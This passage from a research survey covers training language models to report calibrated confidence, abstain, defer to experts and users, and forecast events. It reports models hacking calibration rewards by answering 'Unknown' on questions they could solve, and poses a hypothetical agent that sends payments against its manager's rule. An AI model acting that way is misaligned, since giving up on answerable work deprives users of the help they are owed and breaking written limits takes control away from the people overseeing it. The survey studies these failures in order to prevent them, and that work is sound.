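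Tan and colleagues prove that a slightly weaker version of these properties (in which "rises" includes staying level) holds exactly when

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} = h(q), \qquad h(q) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The first two conditions ensure that an honest report maximizes the expected reward. They make the slope of the expected reward equal to $(q-p)\,h(q)$, so the reward never falls as $q$ rises toward $p$ and never rises once $q$ has passed it. The last condition ensures that effort to answer correctly never lowers an honest model's expected reward. That reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0$ because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does so at every confidence level.

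RLCR only just passes this test, with $f(q) = 1-(1-q)^2$ and $g(q) = -q^2$, which give $h(q) = -2$ and $f(0) = g(0) = 0$. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers $f(0)$ to −1, and the test fails. An honest model then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when it has less than an even chance of being right, so it would do better to give up on those questions. Rewarding correctness alone also passes the weak version of the test, because giving up never earns more than trying, but it gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly.

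The logarithmic penalty can fail because it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues showed this in a toy game in which the model saw up to five draws from a random process, predicted the next one, and could give an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty reached 59.5% accuracy, so it was unclear whether the problem would occur in practice.

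Tan and colleagues found that rewarding calibration can lower accuracy on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on two maths sets and two versions of HotpotQA, and ran smaller tests on two other models. Pure Brier and pure logarithmic rewards gave accuracies near zero everywhere. The doubled Brier penalty had subtler effects. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, accuracy was 53% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63%, 43% and 21% with a reward for correctness alone. The model gave up mainly on questions where its estimated chance of success was low, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

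In those transcripts, the model had stopped trying on many questions it could have answered. A developer might mistake this for intellectual humility, because the model admits ignorance on the hard questions. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem if accuracy on easy questions improves at the same time.

The theory is better at identifying which rewards give a model an incentive to hack than at predicting whether the model will do so. The same doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, but drove it to zero on the other maths set, DeepMath. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to later work. A reward that passes the theoretical test can also lower accuracy. On DeepMath, the RLCR reward lowered it by one or two points, and another reward that passes lowered it from 53% to 33% on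 the easy problems.

### Other methods and the choice of rule

Scoring rules can also be used without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability that a model assigns to each confidence value from 0 to 100 and adjust the model to reduce the expected Brier score over all of them. Averaged over five datasets, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B, which did not improve on grade-school maths. The models were trained on numerical confidence values, but some of the benefit carried over when they had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, argue that when the labels are known, applying a scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less noise.

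Lee and Lee's RL-ARC keeps the RLCR reward and has the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. On unfamiliar datasets, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. AUROC was 0.54 for both RLCR and RL-ARC, so adding the second confidence lowered the model's stated confidence without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC also rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

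The added penalties also bend the incentive. If both have weight $w$, a little calculus shows that the best answer confidence is

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + w\,p(1-p)}$$

which is below $p$ unless the model is certain. With $w = 1$ and $p = 0.6$ it is 0.48. A reward that favours some understatement will look good on models that are overconfident, and this may account for part of the improvement.

The choice of scoring rule affects the trained model even when all the options are strictly proper. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper rules, which all give the same incentive to be truthful, to train models to forecast real events. The models differed little in overall accuracy but noticeably in calibration and in the structure of their errors. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best discrimination,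 while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

Tan and colleagues produced such differences deliberately. They designed rewards that pass their test but punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, and the trained models mostly leaned toward the error that their reward punished less. So two developers who both grade confidence against the facts could still end up with systems that err in different directions. This weakens the case for convergence somewhat. All the rules have the same optimum, which the facts determine, but training doesn't reach it, and the choice of rule influences whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident.

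### Every method needs a label

Every one of these methods needs something to mark the answer right or wrong, even ConfTuner, which needs no examples of correct confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program can make training unstable. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors can also affect the model's confidence, and their theory covers only answers that are completely right or completely wrong.

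Some checks on confidence need no answer key. If a model gives several different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR came close to this on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets the totals went over 1, but by less than for models trained with RLVR. A developer could test for this on any question with mutually exclusive answers, but a model that is consistently 90% sure of the same wrong answer would pass.

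A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its true estimate of the probability of whatever the label measures. If answers are graded by exact match, the model learns to estimate the chance that its answer matches the key, and it must allow for correct answers being marked wrong because they are worded differently. If a judge's opinion supplies the label, the model learns to estimate the chance that the judge will approve. Suppose a developer trained a model on advice about Willa's children and had a panel mark each reply fair or unfair. Even if the model became perfectly calibrated, its "80% sure that this is fair" would mean an 80% chance that the panel approves.

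## When can a decision to abstain or defer be marked right or wrong?

A model that is 70% sure of an answer can give it, abstain (decline to answer because it isn't sure enough), or defer (pass the question to someone more likely to get it right). The choice depends on the model's confidence and on how serious an error would be, so a 30% risk of error may be acceptable in a pub quiz but not when choosing a drug dose.

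### A penalty for wrong answers

Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose testing language models in the same way and telling them the penalty in advance. The rule has one setting, a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can therefore expect this score from answering:

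$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when this condition holds.

Suppose $t = 0.75$, so that a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 70% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. If $t = 0$, there is no penalty and every guess is worth making. Most benchmarks work like this. Kalai and colleagues' earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know".

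A trainer can't mark a single abstention right or wrong just by looking up the answer. If a model abstained when it was 70% sure, the answer it would have given may well have been correct. Abstaining was still the better decision, because answering 100 such questions would have lost about 20 points. The trainer has to check results over many questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions. The model should be right on more than a share $t$ of the questions it answers, and it should decline questions of which it would have got less than a share $t$ right. The trainer can check the second condition only by making the model answer the questions it declined. Both conditions concern averages, so a model could meet them at $t = 0.75$ and still answer some questions on which it has only a 60% chance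 of being right.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which systems score well. They gave four leading models from 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice independently and abstains if the answers conflict.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and safeguard |
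|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they used the penalty. The models abstained more when the instructions stated a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, every model had a negative score at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

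AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reports wrong answers separately from abstentions. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57%, the highest on the benchmark at the time, and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of the remaining 43% of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. So out of 100 questions, it got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and declined 6. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score 20, and with a penalty of 3, it would score −54. The second score is a slightly unfair measure, since the model had not been told about the 3-point penalty.

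### Training a model to abstain

Wu and colleagues first tried the obvious method of drawing a random threshold for each maths problem, stating the rule in the prompt, and rewarding the model by that rule. The model, a small open one (Qwen3-4B-Instruct), refused about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even at $t = 0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model states a confidence with every answer, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below $t$. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, rescaled to keep the penalties finite. This equals the RLCR reward of the previous section.

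The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. With a threshold of 0.5, the small trained model made the right decision on 78% of them, either answering correctly or declining when its answer was wrong. The same model trained only for correctness scored 39%, and GPT-5 scored 72%. The small model solved only 40% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68%, so their scores need different baselines. The small model could have scored 60% by always declining, and GPT-5 could have scored 68% by always answering. Judging when to answer therefore gained the small model about 18 points over its baseline and GPT-5 about 4.

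The result on SimpleQA, after training only on maths, is much weaker. The model knew the answer to just 6% of the questions, so declining every question would have been right 94% of the time. It made the right decision on 54%, so it gave wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions. Before the training it had made the right decision on only 14%, so some of what it learned did carry over. The abstract's claim that its calibration error is on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro holds only for Gemini. The model's error was 0.46, compared with 0.45 for Gemini and 0.31 for Grok.

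A model can also abstain on part of an answer. Wu and colleagues trained versions that mark each step of a solution with a confidence, so that a user can see which steps to check. They had labels only for final answers. In the better version, the confidence of the whole solution is the lowest confidence of any step, which encourages the model to assign its lowest confidence to the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging which steps were correct, the chance that a correct step had higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 62% to 79%.

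### Choosing the threshold

Ground truth can show whether a model that claims 70% confidence is right 70% of the time, but not whether 70% is enough to justify answering. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake that misleads a student. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the problem, the application and the users, and they accept thresholds that may be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the instructions state them.

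Stating the confidence threshold makes an exam fair, but Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely include one in their questions. A deployed model therefore has to estimate the stakes itself or follow a default that reflects its developer's view of how bad mistakes are. Two medical chatbots could have the same knowledge and calibration even if one declines to answer when its confidence is below 95% and the other only when it is below 60%.

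Developers make this choice even when they train on confidence and never mention a threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward which passes their weaker test for honesty and effort amounts to a collection of abstention quizzes with different thresholds. If $w(t)$ is the weight on the quiz with threshold $t$, then a right and a wrong answer with confidence $q$ earn

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

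plus constants that don't depend on $q$, provided that the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The integrals stop at $q$ because a model with confidence $q$ answers every quiz whose threshold is below $q$ and skips the others. The RLCR reward corresponds to $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, for example. None of these rewards makes a dishonest report pay better than an honest one, but they differ in how much a mistake costs at each level of confidence. That helps to explain why training with different proper rules produces models that err in different directions.

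Wu and colleagues tried a second weighting, which emphasises thresholds near 0 and near 1. On BeyondAIME, the resulting model's ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, improved more than the evenly weighted model's, but the model was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.85 against 0.90). They also trained it with a different algorithm, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

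### Handing a case to an expert

When a model in a hospital abstains, somebody still has to decide. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the name "learning to defer" for systems that take into account who will handle the cases they pass on. Such a system should pass on the cases that the expert will judge better than it would. These may not be the cases it finds hardest, because a radiologist may be unable to read a blurred scan either.

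The cost rule is simple. Let $p_m$ be the model's chance of being right on a case, $p_e$ the expert's chance, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured in errors. Keeping the case has an expected cost of $1 - p_m$, and handing it over costs $(1 - p_e) + c$. The model should therefore defer when

$$p_e - p_m > c$$

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on cases like this one and the expert 80%. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 0.30 errors, and deferring has an expected loss of 0.20 plus a penalty for asking the expert. If the penalty is 0.05, the loss from deferring is $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$, so the model should defer. If the penalty is 0.15, that loss rises to 0.35 and the model should keep the case.

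Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train a system to follow such a rule. Their system has a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides when to defer. A tiny change to the system's parameters usually changes no decision, so a plain count of errors gives the training algorithm no information about how to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth loss and prove that it is consistent, meaning that a system that minimises the loss perfectly also minimises the original error count.

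The system treats "defer" as one more label beside the possible diagnoses. Each training case raises the score of the true diagnosis, and also that of "defer" if the expert got the case right. With enough data, the scores become proportional to the probabilities that each diagnosis is true and that the expert is right. In the example, the best diagnosis and "defer" would have scores in the ratio 0.7 to 0.8, so the system would defer if asking the expert were free.

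Marking a deferral right or wrong requires knowing both the truth about each training case and what the expert decided. Hospitals often have only one of these. They may know how a patient fared but not what the senior cardiologist would have thought, because nobody asked her. If the records contain her opinion only on difficult referrals, they will make her look less accurate than she is. More recent research, such as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), covers choosing among several experts. The work that paper cites includes methods for handling missing expert opinions and for limiting how many cases each expert receives.

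A model also can't learn the skill from average accuracies alone. Suppose half the cases are routine, and the model is right on 90% of them while the expert is right on 70%. On the other half, which depend on the patient's history, the model is right on 50% and the expert on 90%. The averages are again 70% and 80%. Always deferring would give 80%, but a model that can tell the two kinds of case apart, and defers only on the second, gets 90%. The extra ten points measure how well it chooses when to defer, separately from the medical knowledge of either the model or the expert. Johnson and colleagues' cardiologist, Daphne, uses the same skill when she asks whether her junior colleague's knowledge applies to this patient.

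The penalty for asking determines when deferring is right, as the threshold does for abstaining. Part of that penalty can be measured, such as the minutes a consultation takes. But the data don't include how much specialist time is worth spending to prevent a missed diagnosis, and a hospital with plenty of specialists could reasonably choose a different amount from a rural clinic.

### Accepting and resisting correction

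When a user objects to an answer, the model has to decide whether to defer. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and users object to half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the model will receive 15 justified objections and 7 mistaken ones, so an answer that drew an objection has only a 32% chance of being right. If users instead object to a fifth of all answers regardless of whether they are right, an objection carries no information and the chance stays at 70%. How much the model should defer therefore depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones, which a developer could measure on questions with known answers.

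If every objection in the training data is mistaken, training against flattery can easily teach a model to ignore objections, because that is the best policy on that data. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured this side effect on three older open models. In the test, a user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, next to its accuracy when the user's question contains a mistake.

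| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy when the user is mistaken | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Beigi and colleagues' method (SMART) | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The step-by-step model accepts almost three quarters of the right suggestions, but this doesn't show open-mindedness, because the model is rarely right when the user is mistaken. Fine-tuning on disagreement helped somewhat when users were mistaken, but the model then rejected more than half of the right suggestions.

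SMART first searches through many lines of reasoning, exploring more of them where the model is less certain. It then trains the model to prefer lines that end in the right answer, with an extra reward for each step that reduces uncertainty about that answer. It therefore never rewards disagreement itself, which may be why acceptance of good corrections stayed high. But the model was only tested on accepting good corrections, not trained to do so. The method is also sensitive to how the challenge is worded. On a LLaMA2 model, accuracy under challenge was 51.6% with the standard phrase ("I don't think that is correct. Are you sure?") and 38.9% with a slightly different one.

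In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models to resist mistaken persuasion and accept correct persuasion at the same time. They built training dialogues in which the persuader is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and found that training on only one kind made models worse at the other. This seems clearly the better approach, and the signal is still verifiable because it depends only on whether the model ends up with the right answer. But the developer has to decide how often the persuader should be right. A model trained on dialogues where nine in ten objections are mistaken will change its answers less readily than one trained on an even split, and the right mixture is probably different for schoolchildren's questions about history than for a doctor's questions about her patients.

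### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or booking travel. It often has to choose between guessing what the user wants and stopping to ask. The user is the expert on her own intentions, so the same kind of rule applies. If the agent has probability $p$ of guessing correctly, a wrong guess incurs a loss $L$, and a question incurs a loss $c$, the agent should ask when $(1-p)L > c$, assuming her answer settles the matter.

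Suppose the agent is 70% sure which of two file names the user would prefer. A wrong choice would take her two minutes to fix, so choosing without asking would take an average of 0.6 minutes of her time. Answering a question would take her one minute, so the agent should choose without asking. If the agent is 70% sure that she no longer needs a database, and restoring the data would take ten hours, deleting it without asking would lead to an average of three hours of restoration work, so the agent should ask.

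The usual tests don't reward asking for clarification. Kalai and colleagues' criticism of right-or-wrong grading covers such requests as well as abstentions. SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming agents, counts only whether the finished code passes its tests, so an agent that stops to ask which of two behaviours the user wants scores the same as one that writes broken code.

Developers could build a better exercise by leaving a requirement out of the instructions, giving it to a simulated user, and deducting a small amount from the agent's score for each question it asks. A program could then check whether the finished work meets the hidden requirement. Developers would again choose the size of the deduction, which would largely determine whether the agent comes across as careful or annoying.

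Records of real use are harder to learn from. Asking the user may have been worthwhile even if the reply confirms what the agent was about to do, just as abstaining may have been right even if the model would have answered correctly. If the agent guesses wrongly instead of asking, the mistake appears in the record only if the user notices and complains.

### When experts disagree

The cases so far have involved one expert and a fact that eventually shows whether she was right. When two cardiologists disagree about whether an operation will extend a patient's life, a system can compare their records on similar patients. This comparison is slow and noisy, especially for a rare condition, but it does provide evidence about which cardiologist is right.

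Now suppose they agree that the operation will add about six months and that recovery will be hard, but disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Their records don't help settle this. The patient is the obvious person to ask, both because she knows best what she cares about and because the decision is hers. Only the first reason is epistemic. If she were badly confused about her own wishes, a son who had known her for 60 years might predict them better, but most people would still want the doctor to ask her.

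A decision to defer is even harder to mark when a question of value concerns several people. In the quarrel over money between Willa's children, an AI adviser could defer to their mother, to a family therapist, to the family's religious tradition, or to what most people in their country consider fair. To learn which of them deserves the most weight, a training program would need cases with a known right answer, but a method like Mozannar and Sontag's would train on whatever labels it was given. If the labels came from a panel of raters, the system would learn to defer to whoever most often agrees with the panel. Developers in Texas and Tokyo could follow the same procedure perfectly and still produce advisers that send the family to different people.

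An adviser who often gets facts wrong, or who contradicts herself from one week to the next, is probably a worse guide to fairness too. But this indirect evidence mostly helps to rule people out. It is unlikely to show whether a thoughtful therapist or a thoughtful priest is the better guide.

### Staying within granted authority

An agent may also have to stop because it lacks permission, however sure it is of being right. The cost rule for deference gives the wrong result here. Under that rule, a model that is right 99% of the time will almost never defer to a manager who is right 80% of the time. But if the manager has told it not to send payments without her approval, it should still wait for her because she has the authority, even though her judgement is less reliable than the model's.

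A program can easily check whether an agent stayed within its limits if someone has written them down. For example, if the agent may read a calendar but not send invitations, the program can search the agent's log for sent invitations. This check works whether or not the restriction was sensible.

Exceeding one's authority is a different fault from overconfidence, and better calibration wouldn't fix it. Suppose the model sends a payment without asking whenever it is 99% sure that the manager would approve. Even if its confidence is accurate and she would approve 99 of every 100 such payments, it has broken her rule every time.

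If developers only penalize breaches of authority, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. They therefore also have to reward finished work and decide how many completed tasks offset one breach. Written limits also have gaps. A user who asks an agent to "tidy up the project folder" hasn't specified whether it may delete last year's backups, and developers can't tell from a log what she would have said. The agent then has to judge how likely she is to object and how much the loss would matter to her, and it should ask unless it is very sure.

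## Can imagining different futures be graded?

Scenario flexibility is the skill of considering the different ways a situation could unfold. It involves thinking of possible scenarios and judging how likely each one is. It mostly concerns questions that don't have an answer yet, such as who will win next month's election, so a program can't look up the answer as it can for a trivia question. Once the event has happened, a formula can grade the judgement of likelihood quite well, but it is much harder to tell whether someone thought of the right scenarios.

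### Scoring several scenarios at once

Suppose Ron, the political consultant, is preparing for an election in which his candidate has a 60% chance of winning outright, a 30% chance of facing a run-off and a 10% chance of losing. The Brier score extends to several outcomes by adding up the squared errors:

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (q_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability Ron states for outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. The worst possible score is now 2.

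If Ron states the true chances, he scores 0.26 after a win, 0.86 after a run-off and 1.26 after a loss, for an average of 0.54. If he gives a win a 100% chance, he scores 0 when he is right and 2 when he is wrong, for an average of 0.80. Giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.67 whatever happens, so being certain of the most likely result is worse on average than having no opinion. Honest probabilities do best for the same reason as with a single confidence value. Any other report raises his average score by the sum of its squared differences from the true chances.

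Forgetting an unlikely scenario therefore worsens the Brier score very little. If Ron never considers losing and gives two thirds to a win and one third to a run-off, his average score is 0.556, only 0.016 worse than the best possible. The logarithmic score is harsher, because it gives an infinite penalty when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. In practice, trainers set a minimum probability to avoid this. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) keeps every probability between 0.001 and 0.999. With a minimum of 0.001, Ron's oversight would raise his average logarithmic penalty from 0.90 to 1.26. This larger increase is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score when training a model to remember unlikely scenarios. But the forecasting company Mantic, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, found training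 more stable with the Brier score.

### Training on questions with known outcomes

Forecasting sites are a ready source of questions. On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. A trainer can take a question that has since resolved, show the model only news from before a chosen date, and score its forecast against the outcome.

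In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast using 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, with the Brier score as the penalty. *Future-as-Label* used the logarithmic score and questions generated from news articles. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates, so one outcome can be used to grade several forecasts.

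| Trained model | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 110,000 | 1,265 (Polymarket) | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market prices: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 (Metaculus, a forecasting site) | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | 230 events, 797 forecasts | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

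The first two rows use the yes-or-no version of the score, in which always answering 50% scores 0.25. The third row uses the multi-outcome formula, in which equal probabilities would have scored 0.771. The 0.190 in the first row comes from combining seven forecasts. Training clearly helped in all three cases, but the crowd forecast better than the trained model in both studies that compared them.

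Some of the improvement may have little to do with imagining scenarios. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can score well if most questions have the same answer. In one Metaculus tournament that Mantic cites, only 18.8% of the relevant questions resolved "yes", so answering 18.8% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.153. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning that most of the dramatic events people ask about don't happen.

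Ye and colleagues tested where their gains came from by giving several models two sets of articles to forecast from, one found by their model before training and the other found after. Every model did slightly better with the second set, by 0.011 to 0.016 points. When the articles stayed the same and the trained model replaced the untrained one as the forecaster, the score improved by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The questions supplied a complete list of outcomes, so the model never had to think of a new one.

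Even when a score is proper, the training algorithm may distort the incentive it creates. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model forecast each question several times and compares each forecast's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 90% once and 100% once. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. But dividing by the spread makes the small gain and the large loss equal in size. Because the gain occurs nine times in ten, training pushes the model towards certainty.

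Turtel and colleagues saw this happen in 2025. With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. The model gave a probability of exactly 0 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

### Keeping the outcome secret

All of this assumes that the model doesn't already know what happened. The safest method is to ask about events that are still open and wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 such questions a day and updates the model as the outcomes arrive. Most developers find waiting too slow and instead use past events from after the end of the model's training data.

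The outcome can still leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, an association that dates from the 2021 riot at the Capitol. Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date doesn't help much. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent.

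Leaked answers in a test make a model look better than it is. In training they can do more damage, because the model is rewarded for spotting the answer instead of weighing the possibilities. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer word for word. A model trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

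### Thinking of the scenarios

Mantic's system comes close to explicitly requiring scenario flexibility. The model, gpt-oss-120b, describes several scenarios that could lead to an event and gives each a weight and a spread of possible dates. A program then combines them into the probability that the event happens by the deadline. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. After training, the model was level with the best general models in the comparison.

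But the reward depends only on the combined probability. Suppose the model gives a planned attack a 10% chance and an accidental escalation a 20% chance, when the true chances are 20% and 10%. The total is 30% either way, so the reward is the same, although a diplomat would prepare very differently for the two events.

Chandak and colleagues went further by having the model name the outcome itself, with questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 of these questions. Under the RLCR reward from the section on confidence, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. If a model accurately reports its probability $p$ of being right, that reward averages $p^2$, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right averages only 0.0025, hardly more than answering "Unknown". The team then added a separate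 point for a right answer, which raised the average for that guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose.

This reward gives a model credit for suggesting unlikely possibilities, which is a step towards grading imagination. On 302 new questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. But each question specified the kind of outcome to look for, and the model named only one such outcome. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because they saw no clear way to grade them.

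In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers at once, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses may be plausible, the model found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three. A model trained with RLCR to give one answer, and sampled three times, found 0.65, partly because it often repeated itself. Simply asking that model for three different answers lowered the average to 0.49. The multi-answer model's first answer was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, however, first-answer accuracy rose from 27% to 48%.

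The results on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs are less encouraging. The model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, but their confidences tended to add up to 1, as if the list were complete. The reward penalised this, but the model rarely tried lower totals, much like the models that never tried low confidence values. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

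DDXPlus can directly grade how well a model thinks of possibilities because its answer key lists every diagnosis that counts as plausible. Real events have no such key, so the record of Ron's election will show which result occurred but not which others he should have considered. Training on outcomes therefore grades how well a model weighs the scenarios on a list. It grades the list itself only when a missing scenario occurs, and even then an unlikely one adds little to the average penalty under the Brier score.

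### Outcomes that never arrive

Many useful scenarios depend on a choice. Ron might warn that his candidate will lose if she skips the debate. If she attends, nobody will find out whether he was right. A trainer could score only the warnings that people ignored, but people probably ignore less convincing warnings more often, so the model would get the least feedback on its most persuasive advice. Past campaigns offer some evidence, if the trainer can decide which ones are similar.

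Other outcomes arrive too late to train the model that predicted them. The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks, but a forecast about 2050 can't be graded until long after the model that made it is obsolete. Developers have to hope that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

Some events may have no stable probability to learn. A probability describes a group of cases that look alike to the forecaster, and when an event has no precedent, it is unclear which cases belong in that group. A single outcome still produces a score, but it can't show whether 60% was a better forecast than 80%. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. Forecasts can instead be scored against market prices, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based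 Event Forecasting* (2026) treats as the best available approximation to the unknown true probabilities. Prices give smoother feedback than outcomes, but they reflect traders' opinions rather than what happened, even if the traders have money at stake.

More questions don't always help, because they may all depend on the same event. Suppose an evenly balanced election decides the answers to 100 questions. A forecaster who answers 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but gives an even chance of a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can top a benchmark by gambling this way. As training data, the same 100 questions would provide little more information about a model's judgement than a single question.

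### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

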